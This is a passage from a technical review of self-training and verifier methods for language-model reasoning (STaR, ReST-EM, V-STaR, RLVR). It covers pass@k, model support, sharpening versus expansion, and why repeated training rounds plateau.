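The score measures how much more probable a solution is under V than under G, and β controls how far V may move away from G. V and G start out identical, so both scores are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability V gives the correct solution and halves the probability it gives the wrong one. The difference in scores is then log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. After training, the system ranks candidates by V(s | x), the probability the verifier gives the whole solution.

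Every correct solution to a problem can form a pair with every wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, these attempts alone give 48 possible pairs. If all 16 fail, the reference solution can still form a pair with each of them, so the verifier can learn from problems that the generator never solves.

Earlier verifiers instead learned to label each solution correct or incorrect. Hosseini and colleagues trained one of these on the same data, but on the GSM8K word problems it did not make good use of more than four candidates. The DPO verifier did better, but it could not replace the generator because its ability to solve problems began to decline after a few training updates.

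### Best-of-k cannot exceed pass@k

Best-of-k is the probability that the solution with the highest verifier score among k candidates is correct. The direct way to measure it is to draw k candidates many times and count how often the winner is right, but this is slow and noisy. Hosseini and colleagues derived an exact formula for a fixed pool of N candidates. Sort the pool by score, from highest to lowest, and number the candidates from 0 to N − 1. Let α_i be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

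best-of-k = Σ_i α_i · C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k), for i from 0 to N − k

Candidate i wins only if the other k − 1 members of the group all rank below it. Since N − i − 1 candidates rank below it, it wins C(N − i − 1, k − 1) groups. The formula divides the total number of groups with a correct winner by the number of possible groups. It assumes that no two scores are equal.

In Hosseini and colleagues' example, N is 10, k is 4, and the correctness values, from highest score to lowest, are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. A correct candidate has the highest score in 84 + 35 + 20 + 4 = 143 of the 210 possible groups of four, so best-of-4 is about 68%. Half of the ten candidates are correct, so pass@1 is 50% and the verifier adds 18 percentage points. But only five of the 210 groups contain no correct candidate, so pass@4 is 205/210, or about 98%.

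A perfect verifier would rank the five correct candidates first. They would then win 84 + 56 + 35 + 20 + 10 = 205 groups, and best-of-4 would equal pass@4. No verifier can do better, because a group with no correct candidate cannot have a correct winner. The same limit, best-of-k ≤ pass@k, holds for every generator and every k. Only a change in the generator can raise it, because a verifier selects solutions and does not create them.

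In the V-STaR experiments, best-of-k levelled off at about 16 candidates, whereas pass@k can never fall as k grows. Either the extra candidates solved few new problems or the verifier failed to pick out the correct ones, and the best-of-k curve alone doesn't show which.

### How large the gains from V-STaR were

Hosseini and colleagues used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA, open models that Meta released in 2023. They trained on GSM8K for mathematics and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, for programming. They also tested the models on two other sets, HumanEval for programming and 150 of the easiest MATH problems. With only 150 problems, the MATH scores have a standard error of up to 4 points from the choice of problems alone.

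V-STaR ran for three rounds with 16 attempts per problem, 48 in total. The main baselines that generated their own training data had the same budget:

| Method | Attempts per training problem | Verifier | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training in rounds | 3 × 16 | no | single attempt |
| Self-training in one round | 48 | no | single attempt |
| Verifier with a generator trained only on reference solutions | 48 | yes | best-of-64 |
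| V-STaR in one round | 48 | yes | best-of-64 |
| V-STaR | 3 × 16 | yes | best-of-64 |

V-STaR scored 6 to 17 points higher than earlier self-training and verifier methods in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. It also outperformed a one-round version of itself that had a verifier and used the same number of attempts, so the gain over that version must come from spreading the attempts over several rounds.

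The comparison with plain self-training is less even. The training budgets match, but at test time V-STaR generates 64 candidates and the self-trained model generates one, so part of the difference reflects the extra attempts. In one MBPP run of a V-STaR variant that also used the verifier during training, the generator solved 46.34% of the problems in a single attempt. Using the verifier to choose from 64 candidates raised this to 53.2%, a gain of about 7 points with the same generator.

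The same caution applies to the finding that the 7-billion-parameter V-STaR beat LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. The larger model had eight worked examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning on the task. If the compute needed to write a solution is proportional to the number of parameters, 64 solutions from the small model take about six times as much compute as one from the large model, not counting the compute the verifier uses to score them.

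Majority voting is a fairer comparison because it also uses many candidates. V-STaR was far more accurate than voting on GSM8K with up to 64 candidates, although its lead shrank slightly beyond that. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. In one problem, Wendi gives each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day and has already given the flock 15 cups and then 25. The final meal should be 60 − 40 = 20 cups. The majority answer was 2, from dividing 40 cups by 20 chickens, but the verifier picked a solution whose final answer was 20.

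None of these baselines includes the answer hint. The self-training baseline in the V-STaR paper is named after STaR but replaces rationalization with 16 sampled attempts. Singh and colleagues mention preliminary experiments with hints but give no figures. The two papers show that repeated sampling works without hints, but not how it compares with hints given the same compute.

### Using the verifier during training

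In standard V-STaR, the verifier does not affect what the generator learns. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using it to choose the training data. They sampled 64 attempts at each MBPP problem, four times as many as usual, and kept up to eight correct ones with the highest verifier scores. They then added wrong attempts, up to a total of 16 attempts per problem. After three rounds, this produced the scores of 46.34% and 53.2% given above. They judged that this offered no substantial gain over the simpler method, but they did not try other tasks or ways of sampling.

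One likely reason is that all the candidates for those eight places had already passed the tests. The verifier had learned to separate correct programs from wrong ones, which is of little use when all the candidates are correct. A verifier might help more in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, but V-STaR's verifier never learned to recognise such cases because its training labels depend on the final answer and mark those solutions as correct.

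*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) puts a learned judge inside the training loop. The judge scores individual steps instead of final answers, and a tree search uses those scores to find better solutions for training. The tree search brings back the search that STaR had removed from expert iteration.

### What later methods kept

PaLM 2 and LLaMA 2 are far behind current models, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest, but repeated sampling without hints has remained in use. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) list five extensions of STaR, including ReST-EM and V-STaR, that draw more samples and leave out rationalization. In their own version of STaR, they kept the hint for tasks such as everyday knowledge but turned it off for mathematics because it made results noticeably worse. They also note that several later methods continue training from the previous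 round's model instead of returning to the base model.

Sampling and filtering are also still used as one stage in training models that learn mainly through reinforcement learning. Koh and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models from 2025, used such a stage to deal with reasoning that was too long, hard to read or in a mixture of languages. Li and Zhang point out in *K-STaR* that most self-training methods still filter by the final answer alone.

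The separate verifier has changed more. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), Sareen, Moss and colleagues, including three of the V-STaR researchers, trained a single model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. The model learned to judge from the attempts that reinforcement learning generates anyway, so the wrong ones again served as examples.

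## What it means for a solution to lie outside a model's support

ReST-EM learns only from solutions that turn up among 32 or 64 samples. Researchers often describe this limit in terms of support, arguing that self-training cannot take a model beyond the support of its base model. The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. By that definition, a language model's support can include every solution or almost none, depending on how one samples, so researchers who make this argument usually use the term more loosely.

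### Strict support

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero at every step. Strict support, the set of all outputs with a probability above zero, therefore contains every text within the model's length limit, including a correct solution to any problem that has a short enough one. By this standard, no training could reach outside the support. Even a program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a given 100-token solution in its support, though it would write that solution only about once in 10^470 tries.

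Some sampling rules give certain tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens to come next, and Singh and colleagues used it with k = 40 to generate training data. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, often 95%, and drops the rest. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. Nucleus sampling at 95% keeps the first two, so a solution that continues with the third or fourth can never appear.

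A low temperature makes the cut remove more tokens. At 0.6, the first token's share rises from 90% to 98.5%. Software usually applies the temperature before the cut, in which case only that token is left. Most of the studies below sample with these two settings.

Greedy decoding produces only one output per problem. On a first attempt in STaR, every other rationale therefore has zero probability of being generated, even if the model scored it almost as highly.

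### Empirical support

A model's empirical support consists of the outputs likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in 64 samples, so it lies outside the model's empirical support for a training loop that makes 64 attempts. An even chance of seeing it requires about 6,900 samples, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000.

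A model can sometimes solve a problem even if it almost never produces any particular solution to it. If it could write 1,000 different correct solutions, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, it would solve the problem about once in 100 attempts. Pass@k measures whether a model can solve the problem at all. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which compares models before and after RLVR, does the same by counting a problem as part of a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check.

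Failure to find a solution is weak evidence that the model cannot produce one. Wu and colleagues note that if all n samples fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 4.6% after 64 failures and 1.2% after 256. Even after 8,192 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700.

### Token-level support

Token-level support applies a threshold to each step instead of the whole text. At a given point, it contains the next tokens that have at least a set probability, say 2%. Checking a finished solution takes one pass of the model, which gives the probability of every token in it. But a solution can pass the check at every token and still be too unlikely to sample in practice. Suppose that at six points only one token works and it has a probability of 3%, while every other token in the solution is certain. The probability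 of the whole solution is then 0.03^6, or about 1 in 1.4 billion.

The check can also fail for a solution that is easy to find. If one token has a probability of 1% and all the others are certain, the solution falls below the 2% threshold, yet at least one of 64 samples will contain it 47% of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the term "multiplicative barrier" for the way success becomes exponentially less likely as a chain of reasoning gets longer. The same multiplication magnifies the benefit of improving individual steps. If practice on easier problems raises each of the six probabilities from 3% to 50%, the probability of the whole solution rises from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 64. Every token was above the threshold from the start, but the solution was too unlikely to sample in practice until the steps improved.

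### Sharpening and expansion

Sharpening moves probability onto good outputs that the model could already produce within a realistic number of samples. Expansion makes correct solutions available that the earlier model would not have produced within that number. Both definitions refer to empirical support, so whether a training run counts as sharpening or expansion depends on the sampling budget. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the change will look like expansion to a researcher who takes 64 samples and like sharpening to one who takes 100,000.

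Wu and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ProRL, a version of it that had gone through unusually long RLVR training. The tasks below come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. The figures are the share of problems solved within the given number of attempts.

| Attempts | Dice, base | Dice, ProRL | Graph colouring, base | Graph colouring, ProRL | Leg counting, base | Leg counting, ProRL |
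|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% | 0% | 88% | 4% | 28% |
| 64 | 20% | 100% | 19% | 100% | 28% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% | 41% | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 100% | 90% | 100% | – | – |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% | – | – | – | – |

With 64 attempts per problem, training seems to have made four fifths of the dice problems solvable, but the base model solves them all with 8,192 attempts, so the whole gain looks like sharpening. Wu and colleagues classify this version of graph colouring as expansion because ProRL still scores higher at the largest number of attempts they show, but by then the base model has reached 90% and is improving rapidly. On leg counting, the base model overtakes the trained one.

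For self-training, a sensible way to decide whether a solution is within a model's support is to check whether the model is likely to produce it in the number of samples the training loop can draw. If a solution takes thousands of attempts to find, a loop that makes 64 will usually miss it, even though the model can produce it.

### Pass@k after training without hints

If training only sharpens a model, its lead over the base model should be large for a single sample and shrink as both models get more samples. Singh and colleagues compared PaLM 2-L before and after ReST-EM and found that the trained model solved more problems at every number of samples they tested, so ReST-EM did not reduce the model's coverage within that range. The gap was usually largest for one sample and narrowed as the number of samples grew.

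Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the curves do cross after RLVR. They compared several open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models led for small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

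Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR models remain bounded by their base models, but their results are less uniform than this suggests. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six different RLVR algorithms. On 821 new competition problems, three of the six trained models matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%, and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, all six did. The leads were at most six problems, while the other three models fell short of the base model on the new problems by about 7, 13 and 17 problems. Pass@256 declined more clearly with longer training. With GRPO, it fell on the new problems from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450, while pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3%.

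One reason ReST-EM did not show the same decline may be that it trained for less time. It ran for only three rounds and restarted from the base model each time, whereas RLVR keeps updating the same model. ReST-EM also trained only on correct solutions and kept at most ten per problem. The two studies also used different models and sampling temperatures (1.0 for the ReST-EM curves and 0.6 for the others), so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

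Yue and colleagues also use perplexity as evidence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a text is predictable for a model. For two AIME problems, they found that the trained model's responses were about as predictable for the base model as the more typical of its own responses. They infer that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, but two problems are limited evidence for this. Perplexity also has the same weakness as token-level support, because any long text has a tiny probability, even if its perplexity is low. For example, a perplexity of 1.2 over 1,000 tokens corresponds to a probability of about 10^−79 for the whole text. The comparison therefore shows that the responses are similar in kind, but not how often the base model would reach the right answer.

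The same paper also shows that training can raise pass@k. A model of the same size, trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k tested. The main difference from ReST-EM and RLVR is that this training data came from outside the model.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's average score can stay the same while it starts solving some problems and stops solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models problem by problem, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem on the mathematics benchmarks. Of 3,404 problems, the later of two ProRL versions solved 48 that its base model never solved and failed 175 that the base model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in all the model pairs they tested.

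Chance accounts for part of this turnover. A model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and fail in the next without having changed, and such flips should produce about as many gains as losses. Chance alone could explain a 14-billion-parameter model's 16 gains and 23 losses, but it can't explain 48 gains and 175 losses.

The main support for the opposing view was ProRL, which Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues presented in 2025 as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can do. According to Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, the argument is that RLVR seems only to sharpen reasoning in areas where base models were already well trained, and can expand it elsewhere. Some of their results fit this argument. Of the 48 new problems, 39 were outside mathematics. On a puzzle called boxnet, ProRL solved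 49% of the problems and the base model 35%, even with 16,384 attempts each.

But boxnet requires answers in a strict data format, and ProRL's training included Reasoning Gym puzzles. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and cleaned up the base model's answers to reduce this advantage, but still list better formatting as a possible cause of the gains. They also suggest that training made the model more reliable at combining steps it could already perform separately, the mechanism proposed in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*.

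Nothing in the goal of RLVR requires losses. Wu and colleagues show this with an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor e^β and then rescales everything to sum to one. If the model solved the problem with probability c before, it now does so with probability

e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

If the initial success rate is c = 0.1% and the update multiplies the weight of correct solutions by 1,000, the success rate rises to about 50%. No new text enters the strict support, the correct solutions keep their relative proportions, and pass@k cannot fall for any k. As β grows without limit, the update becomes the exact E-step of ReST-EM. Losses in pass@k must therefore come from factors that this ideal update leaves out, such as the small number of samples per problem and the sharing of one set of parameters across all problems.

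Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to how RLVR distributes training across problems. RLVR typically makes eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already within about 10^−15 of 1. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. The estimate can be too high, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes show a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 92%. Even so, most of the possible improvement in pass@256 is on problems where all eight attempts failed.

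To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. A model would learn nothing from these problems under standard GRPO, but their method gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, so training makes the sampled wrong solutions less likely without showing the model a correct one. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. It tended to fall when the model trained only on problems it already solved more often, and the higher the success rate, the larger the drop.

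Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, although more of the previously solvable ones stopped being solvable. These gains are weaker evidence of expansion than the restricted training, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time and may succeed in the next test by luck. The restricted training compares two models on the same benchmarks with the same budget, but it covers only one model size and one training set.

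Chen and colleagues used the finding to design a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It was the only one of four methods that kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all four benchmarks. The gain was 10 points on the 2025 AIME, or three problems out of 30, and at most 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks. Its single-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's on all four.

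Another reply, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about where the losses occur. It sorts problems by how the base model handles them and traces the decline to those the model solves only rarely. The model has little to lose on problems it never solves. The paper proposes a method to protect existing solutions and does not claim that the method finds new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sharpening view on different grounds. It reports that RLVR changes a model's final output distribution but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. That result concerns one kind of error and doesn't show which problems a model can solve.

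### Lucky guesses, small tests and the choice of k

Under pass@k, a correct final answer counts even if it was a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts, 64% within 1,024 and 99.97% within 8,192. At 8,192 attempts, random guessing would probably have beaten both models in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024 and an earlier version of ProRL solved 25.

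Real models don't guess uniformly, but RLVR makes their final answers less varied. With ProRL, the average entropy of the final answers, which measures how widely they are spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A model that repeats the same few answers will make fewer lucky guesses, so some of the base model's lead at large k may come from the trained model's fewer lucky guesses, not from a loss of ability. The risk of confusing the two is greatest where few answers are possible. In one Reasoning Gym task on which the base model overtakes ProRL, the model must say how two family members are related, and 1,024 attempts are enough to try every plausible word.

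*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection and proposes a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. With τ at 10%, for example, occasional lucky guesses no longer count. But the measure is poor at separating expansion from sharpening, because a problem whose success rate rises from 1% to 20% would count as newly covered even though the base model could already solve it in a hundred or so attempts.

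A more direct remedy is to check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and another language model accepts its rationale. Wen, Liu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while its RLVR-trained version produced sound reasoning much more consistently. Their judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, and its mistakes could add up over many attempts, just as lucky guesses do. To limit this, they had it check each rationale several times and also reported results that required every check to pass.

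To check whether rare correct answers were just lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound rationale for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a subset of AIME without easily guessed problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. In these small samples, the models solved most of the problems at least once without relying on a lucky guess.

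Programming provides stronger evidence, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross there too. Wu and colleagues tested the earlier ProRL version on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 2,048 attempts per problem, and found that it gained 10 of 323 problems and lost 21. Guessing probably inflates the base models' advantage on short numerical answers, but it can't explain all of that advantage.

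Small benchmarks add noise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the lead can switch between the base and trained models as k changes, for no evident reason. When Chen and colleagues tested a simple RLVR method on the 2025 problems, it was 0.8 points behind the base model at k = 64, 0.7 ahead at k = 128 and 3.3 behind at k = 256. A claim that training has expanded or narrowed a model's abilities needs a larger test, or at least the same pattern on several small ones.

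### How many samples sharpening needs

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues (2024) formalize sharpening, in which a model samples responses, scores them itself, and trains to produce the best ones more often. They prove that the number of samples needed must grow with a coverage coefficient, which is large when the base model rarely writes a good response. Filtered self-training uses an answer key instead of the model's own scores, but it also has to sample a correct solution before it can reinforce one. Sampling a solution with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average.

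The bound describes the worst case over possible classes of models. A model may still learn something from easy problems that makes it more likely to solve hard ones, and it would then need fewer than the 1/p attempts the base model would have needed. GPT-J did this in the addition experiments without hints, where it mastered sums of one length before the next. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* similarly argues that in RLVR, repeated training on solvable problems lets a model develop the abilities it needs for problems it previously couldn't solve. This requires easier problems that use the same steps.

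## Why repeated rounds of self-training stop helping

The main reason to repeat self-training is that training on easy problems helps the model solve harder ones. Without this transfer, the model would solve no more problems in several small rounds than in one large round. Later rounds help in practice, but their gains soon shrink, and accuracy sometimes falls.

### Why one exact round would be enough

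Suppose that training could set the model's distribution for each problem separately, and that the loop could draw unlimited samples. The E-step of ReST-EM, followed by a perfect M-step, would then turn the base model's distribution π_0 into

π_1(s | x) = π_0(s | x) · R(x, s) / P_0(x)

All the probability now lies on correct solutions, so P_1(x) = 1. A second round applies the same rule to π_1:

π_2(s | x) = π_1(s | x) · R(x, s) / P_1(x) = π_1(s | x)

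The last step holds because R is 1 for every solution that π_1 can still produce. The second round and all later rounds therefore change nothing. The model in the earlier example, which wrote two correct solutions 3% and 1% of the time, would write them 75% and 25% of the time after the first round and stay there. A rationale that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also has R = 1, so its probability would also stay the same after the first round.

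Limited sampling changes this picture only slightly. If all n attempts at a problem fail, the model's distribution over solutions to that problem stays the same, and so do its odds in the next round. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, T rounds find at least one correct solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(nT), the same as one round of nT attempts. Later rounds can also help if earlier ones stop training too soon. If one round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by ten, three rounds multiply them by a thousand, but a longer first round could have done the same.

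If several rounds of self-training beat one round with as many samples and enough training, then training on some problems must change how the model handles others. Singh and colleagues made this comparison on MATH by fine-tuning PaLM 2-L once on three times the usual number of solutions per problem, all written by the base model. The resulting model scored 40.3% on the test set, while the ordinary loop reached 41.0% after two rounds, with a third fewer samples, and 41.9% after three. More training in the single round would probably not have closed the gap, because their algorithm trains each round until validation accuracy stops rising.

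These differences are small. The choice of the 5,000 test problems gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, and random variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. But V-STaR also beat a one-round version of itself with the same sampling budget, on different models and tasks, so later rounds seem to provide a benefit that extra samples from the base model do not.

### A theory in which every round helps

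Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL-STaR* that accuracy can rise in every round and approach 100%. In their setting, different problems share reasoning steps, so this result need not contradict the argument above.

The proof needs several assumptions. Every rationale has the same number of steps, and the model sees only the previous step, not the original question, when it writes the next one. Each step has M possible states, and each problem has exactly one correct path through them. The model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong states. Samples are plentiful, and training exactly reproduces the frequency of each step in the filtered data. Chang and colleagues also leave out STaR's answer hint.

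The smallest case has two problems, A and B, with two steps and two states per step. Let δ measure how far a step is above chance, so that the model takes the right step with probability (1 + δ)/2. If δ is 0.2, each step is right 60% of the time. The model then reaches the correct answer either by taking two right steps, which happens 36% of the time, or by taking two wrong steps that cancel out, which happens 16% of the time. Its accuracy is 52%, and the filter accepts both kinds of path.

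If each problem had its own distribution, the first round would raise accuracy to 100%, but 31% of the rationales would still contain cancelling errors after every later round. Here, however, a wrong first step on problem A leads to the middle state that belongs to problem B, and the model can't tell which problem it is working on. In the training data from that state, B's correct paths are more than twice as common as A's paths with cancelling errors, so the model learns mostly from the correct ones. After one round, each step is right 69% of the time. Accuracy is only 57%, because errors now cancel less often, but further rounds raise it to 72%, 93% and 99.7%.

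The rule behind these numbers gives both steps the same new value of δ:

δ_new = (δ_1 + δ_2) / (1 + δ_1 · δ_2)

If both steps start at chance, δ_1 = δ_2 = 0 and training improves nothing. A correct answer is then equally likely after right and wrong steps, so filtering for correct answers doesn't favor right steps. If only one step is at chance, the other makes a correct answer slightly more likely after a right step, and training can use that difference to improve. In longer chains with more states, the loop can likewise recover from one step at chance but not from two.

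Chang and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 and two other small models, which they first trained on deliberately noisy reasoning. One task was to convert a number from 0 to 7 into binary in three steps. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the models exaggerated the most frequent steps in the data. This tendency also let the models improve somewhat when two steps started at chance, but they still fell well short of the near-perfect accuracy they reached otherwise.

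*RL-STaR* explains how later rounds can help, but it predicts near-perfect accuracy where real runs level off. It measures success only on the training problems, so it can't show overfitting. It also assumes unlimited samples, so every solvable problem gets a correct attempt, and exact fitting, so the model learns from every correct attempt. The plateau in real runs must come from something these assumptions leave out.

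### When real runs level off

Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on the training problems rose roughly linearly with each round of ReST-EM, but accuracy on new problems did not improve as steadily. On MATH, test gains were small after the first round. On APPS, the first round brought most of the gain, and further rounds lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval.

"Beyond Human Data" suggests that the decline may come from overfitting to a small set of problems, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH and suffered more from repeated rounds. The widening gap between training and test accuracy shows that the model was learning things about the training problems that did not carry over to new ones. The evidence that the small set caused this is weaker, because the two curves come from different subjects and different models, PaLM 2-L on MATH and PaLM 2-S* on APPS.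 Another experiment varied the number of MATH problems, but only for a single round, so it can't show whether a larger set postpones the decline.

V-STaR levelled off without getting worse. Its accuracy on the MBPP programming tasks rose over three rounds, more because of new verifiers than new generators. Hosseini and colleagues then trained a fourth generator and verifier, which added 0.3 percentage points, or one or two problems on a test set of 500. V-STaR's training data included human solutions and solutions from earlier rounds, which may be why its accuracy didn't decline as ReST-EM's did, but no experiment has tested this.

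The number of rounds before a plateau means little by itself, because methods put very different amounts of training into a round. STaR's first round uses only 320 examples, whereas ReST-EM trains on all the correct solutions up to its limit per problem. Koh and colleagues ran both methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a large compute budget, and recorded the best test accuracy and the round that produced it:

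| Method | ARC-C (science) | CommonsenseQA | CLadder (causal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 71.6%, round 13 | 72.2%, round 25 | 53.4%, round 25 |
| STaR, continuing from the previous model | 73.2%, round 18 | 74.6%, round 19 | 94.2%, round 28 |
| ReST-EM | 70.8%, round 4 | 72.8%, round 2 | 53.4%, round 5 |
| AdaSTaR | 73.8%, round 10 | 78.0%, round 20 | 95.6%, round 23 |

On CommonsenseQA, ReST-EM peaked after two rounds and STaR after 25, but STaR's 25 rounds used less than twice as much compute.

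The table also suggests that part of the plateau comes from restarting at the base model. CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, so half of all blind guesses pass the filter. The two methods that restart in every round stayed close to chance, while the version of STaR that continued from the previous model reached 94.2%. Small improvements can add up when training continues, whereas a restarted round has to move the model all the way from its original state. CLadder is an extreme case, since continuing raised STaR's best score by only 0.5 to 3.8 points on the other five tests that Koh and colleagues used.

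This doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues' finding that restarting worked better on HumanEval, because Koh and colleagues tested each model only on new questions from the dataset it had trained on. Continuing to train the same model may improve it more on one task while making it worse on others.

### Problems that stay unsolved

Problems for which the model produces no correct attempt are certainly one cause of the plateau, and even reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves many training problems unsolved. *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still failed 8.8% of the GSM8K training problems and 22.0% of the MATH training problems after training on both sets with GRPO, an RLVR method.

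A correct attempt doesn't guarantee learning either. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO and looked at the problems each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They ran every experiment three times and called a problem unlearnable if the model found correct solutions during training but solved it less than 10% of the time at the end of all three runs.

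| Share of the hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct attempt in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |
| Correct attempts, but unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Learned in all three runs | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |

In the exact case described above, a single correct sample would be enough to solve a problem for good. Chen, He and Zhao tested whether the middle row could be explained by correct attempts being too rare to have much influence. They gave every problem the same mixture of one correct and seven wrong attempts in each update, drawing extra samples and reusing old correct ones where necessary. The learnable problems improved more slowly than before, and the unlearnable ones still did not improve. Neither training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 attempts each nor fine-tuning on correct solutions from another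 model closed the gap.

The experiments also ruled out two safeguards in GRPO, the training algorithm, as the cause. One limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Both could in principle suppress unusual correct solutions. But the correct solutions to unlearnable problems were about as probable under the starting model as those to other problems, and relaxing either safeguard made no difference.

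The unlearnable problems did stand out for how little they had in common with the rest of the training set. For 100 problems from each group, Chen, He and Zhao sampled 1,000 attempts and used the correct ones to compute the gradient, which is the direction in which training on them would move the model. They then measured how similar the gradients were across problems. Easy problems had similar gradients, but each unlearnable problem's gradient pointed in a different direction from those of easy problems, learnable problems and even other unlearnable ones.

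This fits the explanation that later rounds work through transfer between problems, since progress on other problems does little to help the model solve one of this kind. Even practice on closely related problems helped little. For each unlearnable problem, GPT-5 wrote five similar problems that required the same strategy, along with subproblems whose answers led to the solution. The small model learned the subproblems easily but could hardly use them to solve the original problem.

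Chen, He and Zhao found that unusual gradients correlate with failure to learn, and they infer that the model has flawed internal representations of these problems. Another possible explanation is that many of the correct attempts were lucky. One problem asks for the volume of a region, which is a prism with a base area of 8 and a height of 4. The model invented a square with an area of 256, multiplied by an unexplained 1/8 and got 32, which is correct. Training on such a solution teaches the model nothing useful. Poor solutions can't be the whole explanation, though, because fine-tuning on another model's correct solutions didn't close the gap.

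The experiments cover only small models, mathematics and GRPO. Expert iteration might leave a different set of problems unlearned. The 10% threshold is arbitrary. With longer training, the model suddenly learned some of the problems classed as unlearnable, but it seems to have memorised them, because its accuracy on new problems fell at the same time.

### Easy problems crowd the training data

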